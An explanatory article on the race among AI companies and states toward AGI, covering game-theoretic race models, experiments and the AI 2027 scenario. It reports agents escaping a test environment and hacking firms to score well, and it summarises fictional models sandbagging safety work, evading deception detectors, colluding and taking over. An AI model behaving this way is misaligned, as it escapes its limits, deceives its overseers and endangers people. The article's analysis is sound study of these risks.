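# The race to build artificial general intelligence, and the factions that would accelerate, halt or prepare for it

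## What the race is, who is in it and what they disagree about

The race to build artificial general intelligence is a competition among a handful of American and Chinese companies to make AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2026 the companies and their suppliers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Governments take part too, as sponsors, regulators and rivals of one another. Some people want the race to go faster, some want it to stop, and some want society to prepare for the result. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of several leading companies have said they want the race to slow down.

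### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so one company can announce that AGI has arrived while its rivals deny it, and people who forecast different dates may just be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

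A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes such models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains them. (The word "laboratory" is a bit quaint by now for businesses worth a trillion dollars or more, but it has stuck.)

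Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives part of a text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next prediction. In later stages, developers reward the model for giving useful answers and for finishing long tasks on its own. A system that carries out tasks this way is called an agent. Training and running AI require computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity. Developers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations that a chip performs.

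Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can achieve those results in ways nobody wanted. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

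Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. Such a loop could raise capability faster than people can check what they have built. Connor Martin goes further in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, arguing that if models are more capable than the people who design them, people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will on them. But alignment research rests on the hope that a system can be more capable than its makers and still do what they intend, and a definition cannot settle whether that hope is sound.

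### The companies and what they compete for

At the end of 2026, the race is between five American companies and a group of Chinese ones. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own models. So does Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX, as TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026) reports. The best-known Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Both have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

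How close the field is depends on whom one asks. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from everyone else and doubts that the others will catch up. He points to revenue, test scores and a result in mathematics, which is decent evidence about 2026 and weaker evidence about 2028. The tempo, at least, is easy to see. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a count in a Hindi-language daily, lists 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. Twelve of them came out in the last six weeks of that period, shortly after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had backed a slowdown. (A count of releases treats a small, cheap model and a flagship alike, so it cannot tell us whether capability was rising as fast as before.)

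In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists several things the competitors are racing for, including AGI itself, self-improving AI, talent, the best models, and the models that merely score best on tests. They also compete for revenue, chips and national standing.

Revenue follows capability quite closely. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then went flat for two months. Unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, which appeared as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), attributed the flat sales largely to the lacklustre debut of its next model, GPT-6.2. The same story's sources put OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly what it would take in over a year at its current rate of sales, at $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's was $81 billion on 31 October,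 as Mint reported from the company's filings in *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The sums for chips and data centres are larger still. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, used what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had told investors by 30 October to put their combined capital expenditure for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That overstates what the four spend on the race, because they rent many of their data centres to other businesses and some of the money has little to do with AI. A laboratory's own commitments are a more direct measure. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing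 capacity and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Commitments this large make slowing down harder, because a company can meet them only if its sales multiply, and sales depend on the next model.

The competitors also invest in and sell to one another. Mint reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it services while competing with it. Nvidia supplies most of the specialised chips, but its largest customers are designing replacements. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, describes Google selling its own chips to nearly 100 outside customers and Microsoft putting a chip of its own into production. So a company can fall behind in models and still profit from a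 rival's success.

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so those who do have some leverage over their employers, because they can object or leave for a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.

### Three races under one name

"The AI race" can mean a race between companies, between the United States and China, or between capability and safety research. Arguments about pace go wrong when a speaker switches from one meaning to another.

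Companies compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, and the penalty for coming second is commercial. Martin says the laboratories see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by competing hard, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. But he also says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which is a little more hopeful. If they lack only that assurance, trustworthy information about what the rival is doing could be enough for both to slow down. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so somebody would have to enforce an agreement.

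Investors add to the pressure, but not uniformly. AI stocks fell in the week when Amodei and Altman called for slower progress, which Martin takes as a sign of strong market pressure against slowing down. But six weeks later Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value after they reported heavy spending on AI, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Shareholders apparently also dislike how much the race costs.

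The race between the United States and China is between governments, which have tools that no company has, such as export controls, subsidies and law. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's own call for restraint is conditional on any slowdown not letting Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

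The race between capability and safety research is about whether people will know how to align and control a system of a given power before somebody builds it. This race doesn't depend on rivalry between companies, so a single company with no competitors would still be in it and could lose. A company can also lead its rivals on every test while falling further behind on safety, since a more capable model is harder to check.

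The three are connected. The usual worry is that competition between companies takes time and money away from safety research, and that competition between states stops governments from stepping in. These are claims about cause and effect that need evidence, which is easy to overlook when people switch between meanings of "race". Someone who says "we must go faster, or China will win" is using the contest between states to justify speed in the contest between companies, without addressing whether the resulting systems will be safe. People who say "whoever races is reckless" are assuming that competition makes the systems less safe, without showing that it does.

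### Four stances

Most positions on what to do fall under four headings.

- Accelerate: build more capable AI as fast as possible, because every year of delay costs lives and wealth that AI could have saved or created. Supporters tend to expect safety problems to yield to ordinary engineering along the way, and they often fear regulation or a foreign lead more than the technology.
- Halt: stop work towards superintelligence until certain conditions are met, for instance convincing evidence that people can control it. Because one reckless developer could undo everyone else's restraint, supporters usually want the stop to bind every company and country.
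- Prepare: assume that very powerful AI may well arrive, and build society's defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment and the like. This stance does not by itself require any particular speed.
- Pace: keep building, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promises that under such a policy "progress will still seem fast".

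These positions address different questions, so one person can hold two of them without contradiction. Accelerating and pacing concern how fast to build AI, halting concerns whether to go on at all for now, and preparing concerns what else people should do in the meantime. Axios, for example, calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration. Yet after the July break-in he said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around its new abilities, which would be pacing for the sake of preparing. Amodei's essay includes, alongside his own conclusion, the best argument for accelerating, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

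People do disagree about what slower progress would achieve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. The case for pacing needs this premise, because if the odds were fixed, slowing down would only delay the risk, and the sensible choices would be to go ahead or to give up the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People who favour a halt have to answer what Martin sees as a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, someone will sooner or later invent it. Anyone who shares that belief will find an indefinite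 halt impractical, so the case for halting depends on showing that the belief is false, or at least that the invention could be a long time away.

One factual question behind these disagreements is whether competition makes developers less careful. A company might shorten its tests or drop a safety promise because a rival is about to release something. But competition could also make developers more careful if customers and regulators punish accidents and companies start to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top. How companies acted when a rival was close behind is better evidence than promises they made without that pressure.

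The employees who signed the July statement argue that no single company or country can slow the race by itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei signed the statement too. Yet on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The two statements are compatible if Anthropic can slow itself without slowing anyone else, but it would then bear the disadvantage while the others raced on.

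## How a race can make every competitor less careful: a formal model

If every company is afraid to slow down alone, all of them can end up taking risks that none of them wanted. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They wrote the paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. People who model AI races still extend or dispute the model.

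In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect the danger directly, because only the winner switches on an AI.

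A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. It runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (The word suggests hatred, but a company that would go bankrupt if it came second also has high enmity in this sense, however well its staff get on with the winner's.)

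### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *D*. With so few precautions its AI works with probability just under *s* − *D*, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. So undercutting pays when

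*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

If the leader chooses anything above *D*/*e*, the laggard will undercut it. If the leader goes below *D*/*e*, it takes on extra risk without gaining anything. So the leader chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity at 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Once enmity is down to 0.2, the safety level reaches its maximum of 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

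Both teams would prefer that both take full precautions. When *e* = 0.4, the leader would then get 1 and the laggard 0.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 in the risky outcome. But full precautions don't last, because the laggard could drop its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. The leader would then reduce its own precautions to regain the lead, and the laggard would respond in the same way, even though neither has misjudged the danger. The cuts continue until the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own.

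### Enmity, numbers and information

To calculate an overall risk, rather than the risk for a given lead, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Complete safety always sets a team back one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is large, cutting corners helps little by comparison.

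With μ = 1, the expected gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points split the range into *n* + 1 pieces that are equal on average. The gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so adding teams tends to put a rival closer behind the leader. At full enmity the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected risk rises from two thirds (67%) with two teams to five sixths (83%) with five.

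At lower enmity, a leader who is further ahead than *e* is already completely safe and gains nothing from a larger lead, so putting the average gap into the formula gives the wrong risk. Averaging the risk over all possible gaps gives 35% for two teams and 60% for five at *e* = 0.4.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

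| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when the teams know nothing. Each team then puts its chance of winning at 1/*n*. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds the same small amount of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and no team knows enough to have a reason to go lower.

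Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As μ grows, the probability that every team is weak shrinks like 1/μⁿ, much faster than the probability of a close second, which shrinks like 1/μ. So when capability matters a lot and enmity is high, the race is safer if teams can't see one another's capabilities, as in the third row. When both are low, openness is safer, because many leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

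Extra teams make the race more dangerous, again with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer because a weak winner becomes less likely. At *e* = 0.5, this happens only once μ passes about 3.8, by which point the risk is around 5% with either two teams or five.

Complete ignorance was a fair description of 2013, when, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. It no longer describes the companies of 2026, which compare their models on the same tests every few weeks. The question now is whether they would be safer if they knew more about each other or less.

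Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think the 2013 answer depends too much on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so they add luck. A team's chance of winning now depends on its lead in score multiplied by a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 model.

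Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because teams have less reason to drop a precaution when the extra speed may not decide the outcome. It also affects which kind of information is more dangerous. In the example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, public information is the more dangerous kind only when *m* is above about 6, where a small lead is nearly certain to win. Below that, two teams that know they are closely matched quickly stop worrying, while a team that doesn't know how close its rival is keeps worrying.

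They illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, with hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans hurried, and in 1961 found that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets four. Physicists in several countries openly published work on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American programme then put speed first. These examples fit the model but don't test it. Between 1939 and 1942 the United States also entered a world war, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and either could explain the hurry.

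### What happens when the assumptions give way

The first assumption to doubt is that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, argued that teams have a reason to be safe in at least some respects, because an unsafe system won't work well in the real world. That is true of some precautions, since customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. But the model still holds if *s* stands only for precautions that delay a team more than they help it, such as holding back a finished product for another month of tests. If most safety work also improves the product, competition erodes only the rest, so the race can do less damage. The model can't be used to work out what share of safety work that is.

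Other models tie safety to time. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety improves at the same fixed rate for both players as they wait, but each is tempted to deploy before the other. This may be closer to the decision companies face. The model assumes that a richer company can't spend money to improve safety faster, which the paper lists as one of its limitations.

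The model also assumes a single prize, though enmity already allows for some sharing, because a team that would do fine in second place has a low *e*. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic should slightly lower their enmity towards it. A promise by the winner to share its profits would be a deliberate way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study such a promise.

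Competitors take even fewer precautions, though, if the losers also switch on their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by letting overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, as it would if both sides were running dangerous tests. Each side's own precautions then protect it less but slow it down just as much.

The 2013 model also makes a long lead look too safe. In it, a laggard that is far behind gives up, so the leader can take its time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) agree when the competitors are only moderately hostile, since a laggard then doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, they find that a wider gap raises the risk, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report.

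In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also examine the number of competitors, using a more economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. In their model, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each would be better off if nobody achieved it, but would rather be first than let another firm get there.

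The third assumption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), assume that only the careless party is harmed. Shared harm gives the teams a common interest, since each of them loses if anyone fails. However, the public is harmed too, and the model leaves out its interests. Each team weighs only the danger to itself against the prize it could win. If precautions cost money as well as slowing the teams down, even two teams with no enmity might therefore accept more risk than bystanders would.

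The model assumes that the teams know how dangerous their systems are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper mainly about rivalry between states, argues that in practice even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The team that most underestimates the risk will take the fewest precautions, believing they are enough, and will also be the fastest. The winner is therefore more likely than the others to have underestimated the risk.

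### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Like Martin, many people describe the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and they usually conclude that agreements to slow down can't last. A philosophy teacher disputes this in a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the post's model, two sides, A and B, can each pause or race towards superintelligence. If both pause, nothing happens. If only one races, it gets superintelligence, and with some probability it loses control and both suffer a disaster; otherwise it wins at the other's expense. If both race, each is equally likely to get there first.

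To see how it works, let winning be worth +10, losing −10 and a disaster −40. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If the probability of losing control is 10%, A's average payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −13 |
| **A races** | +5 | −4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In both columns, A does better by racing, and B's payoffs mirror A's, so both race and get −4 each, instead of the 0 they would each get if neither raced.

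Now raise the probability of losing control to 40% and leave everything else alone:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −22 |
| **A races** | −10 | −16 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. A pause by both sides is stable because neither gains by breaking it. A race is also stable, since a side that expects the other to race is better off racing.

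The change comes when racing against a rival who has paused stops being worth it. This happens when the probability of losing control reaches W/(W + X), where W is the value of winning and X is the size of the disaster. In the example, this threshold is 10/50, or 20%. It would be 50% if the disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it were nine times as bad. The post quotes a writer who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, and replies that this is true only for people who mind doom no more than they like winning. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

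An agreement to pause needs an enforcer in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt each side needs only enough confidence that the other is really pausing, which makes verification the hard part. The post says a bit too little about how much confidence that takes. In the second table, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above 37.5%. If the probability of losing control were 25%, just past the threshold for a stag hunt, A would need to be more than 75% sure. The post is correct that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, but the confidence each side needs does, so people who stress how bad losing would be have a point even in a stag hunt.

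Disagreement between the two sides about the danger is also a problem. A side that puts the risk at 5% has good reason to race while its rival, which puts it at 40%, waits for reassurance. A commenter on the post adds that superintelligence could determine whether an ageing person dies or lives more or less forever. A leader who thinks in those terms values winning far more, which raises the threshold.

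*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. The payoff table leaves out this effect because it treats B's choice as settled before A moves.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had already listed five things that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to cells of the table. Shared upside means both sides gain a lot if both are responsible, and shared downside means both lose a lot if neither is. Low exposure means a side doesn't suffer much if it is careful and the other isn't, and low advantage means it doesn't gain much by cheating on a careful partner. The fifth is trust that the other side will cooperate. The paper suggests correcting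 mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that the parties' interests conflict more than they do. This helps when a rival is mistaken, but not when it correctly believes that it would gain by cheating.

In newer models, the race unfolds over time and the level of danger matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that share a risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, so a firm that breaks a deal gets a head start before anyone notices.

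Secrecy looks bad here, whereas it could be good in the 2013 model, where teams could not make agreements. Hiding how close a rival is can prevent panic, but once teams can make agreements, it also hides cheating. Armstrong and colleagues anticipated this problem in a footnote, warning that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### People playing the race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, provides some evidence about whether people behave like the teams in these models. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on 43 games that three of them had run between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its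 research effort among projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator then worked out what happened, often with dice.

When all research was public, the company teams almost always started racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Agreements to go slowly were rare, and at least one side usually broke them. Pausing was apparently easier earlier on. Some groups paused development before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better.

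The games also departed from the assumption of a single winner. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each rolled separately for safety, and one failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51%.

These games should not be treated as 43 experiments. The three facilitators designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, decided what the players' actions led to, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, and they ran no version without rivals for comparison. The players also knew that no real catastrophe would follow and that they might lose by waiting. Still, at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and no team waited, which suggests that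 familiarity with the risks is not enough to make people wait.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran something closer to a proper test, with 338 people whom they recruited online. They paired the participants as competing companies. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. The points for the round were:

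| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end got 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

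The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The scoring may explain the first failure. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once and the other doesn't react, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, with at most a 10% chance of losing them. That is worth about 99 points on average, so choosing Unsafe once raised a player's expected score even in the group with the highest risk.

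The paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned. The strongest finding is that people copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, when two players were level and had both been playing Safe, the odds that one would play Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the other had just switched to Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and loses significance when first-round choices are excluded. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappears or reverses. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

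*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has AI language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. That may matter if companies start taking strategic advice from their own models, but it is little evidence of how executives behave.

Copying fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but it could also make players more careful, since they tended to switch to Safe after a rival had played Safe. The experiment can't show that competition itself makes people careless. Every participant had a rival, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A direct test would need some participants to develop the technology alone, and others to face a disaster that wipes out both players' points.

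## AI 2027 and the dispute over how much time is left

Models of an AI race don't include dates, but people who argue about its pace nearly always have dates in mind. The best-known dates come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which narrates a race to superintelligence month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. For *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

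### From automated coding to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its American competitors by three to nine months, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research, because the more of its research it automates, the faster it can improve its next model. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

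| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person | 50 |

In AI 2027, coding comes first because a computer can check whether a program works, which makes it easy to train on. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best programmers at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress only quadruples, because experiments still need chips and people still have to choose good experiments. So OpenBrain has Agent-3 build training exercises for the skills it lacks, including choosing experiments. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms. The other half comes from computing power,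 which grows no faster than before, so multiplying algorithmic progress by 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China merges its AI companies into one project around DeepCent. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is two months behind the leading American company.

OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. It rewards honesty only where somebody can check, so it also rewards lies that nobody catches. As far as such words fit a machine, Agent-4 ends up wanting to finish tasks and advance AI research, and it treats its rules as an annoyance. In September, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Tools that look for deceptive thoughts also keep raising alarms, but they are prone to false alarms.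 The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to pause.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with OpenBrain's small lead and high enmity would be expected to cut its precautions. Unlike the teams in the model, though, OpenBrain's committee doesn't know how dangerous its systems are. It can interpret the same evidence as a warning or a false alarm, and with a rival two months behind, it is much more convenient to call it a false alarm.

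### Two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than people, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the government. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. Both countries let their AIs direct an arms build-up. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace that suits them, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

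In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up progress only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the president has OpenBrain take over most of the computing power of five American competitors, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. A very small number of people remain in control, and a footnote likens the committee to an elite that can shape all later generations as it pleases.

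Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the course they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking how people would most likely stay in control, starting from the same point. They say neither ending is a recommendation, though they do think the committee should vote to slow down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt, praises the scenario in *Thoughts on AI 2027* but calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown ending depends on several miracles.

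The events in AI 2027 are invented, so they can't show that racing causes disasters, but they can show what a particular disaster requires. In this scenario, people have to lose the ability to read their models' reasoning, which happens in March 2027, when OpenBrain's models start to think in long lists of numbers instead of words. AI 2027 concedes that if the models that automate research still think in readable English, hidden goals will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better. OpenBrain's close rival, DeepCent, matters because it gives people a reason to ignore a warning. A close rival would do far less harm if the warning were clear enough or the model were actually safe.

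### How the dates have held up

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They also preferred specific events to vague ones, even though a detailed story is less likely to come true.

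In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published with the underlying spreadsheet. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

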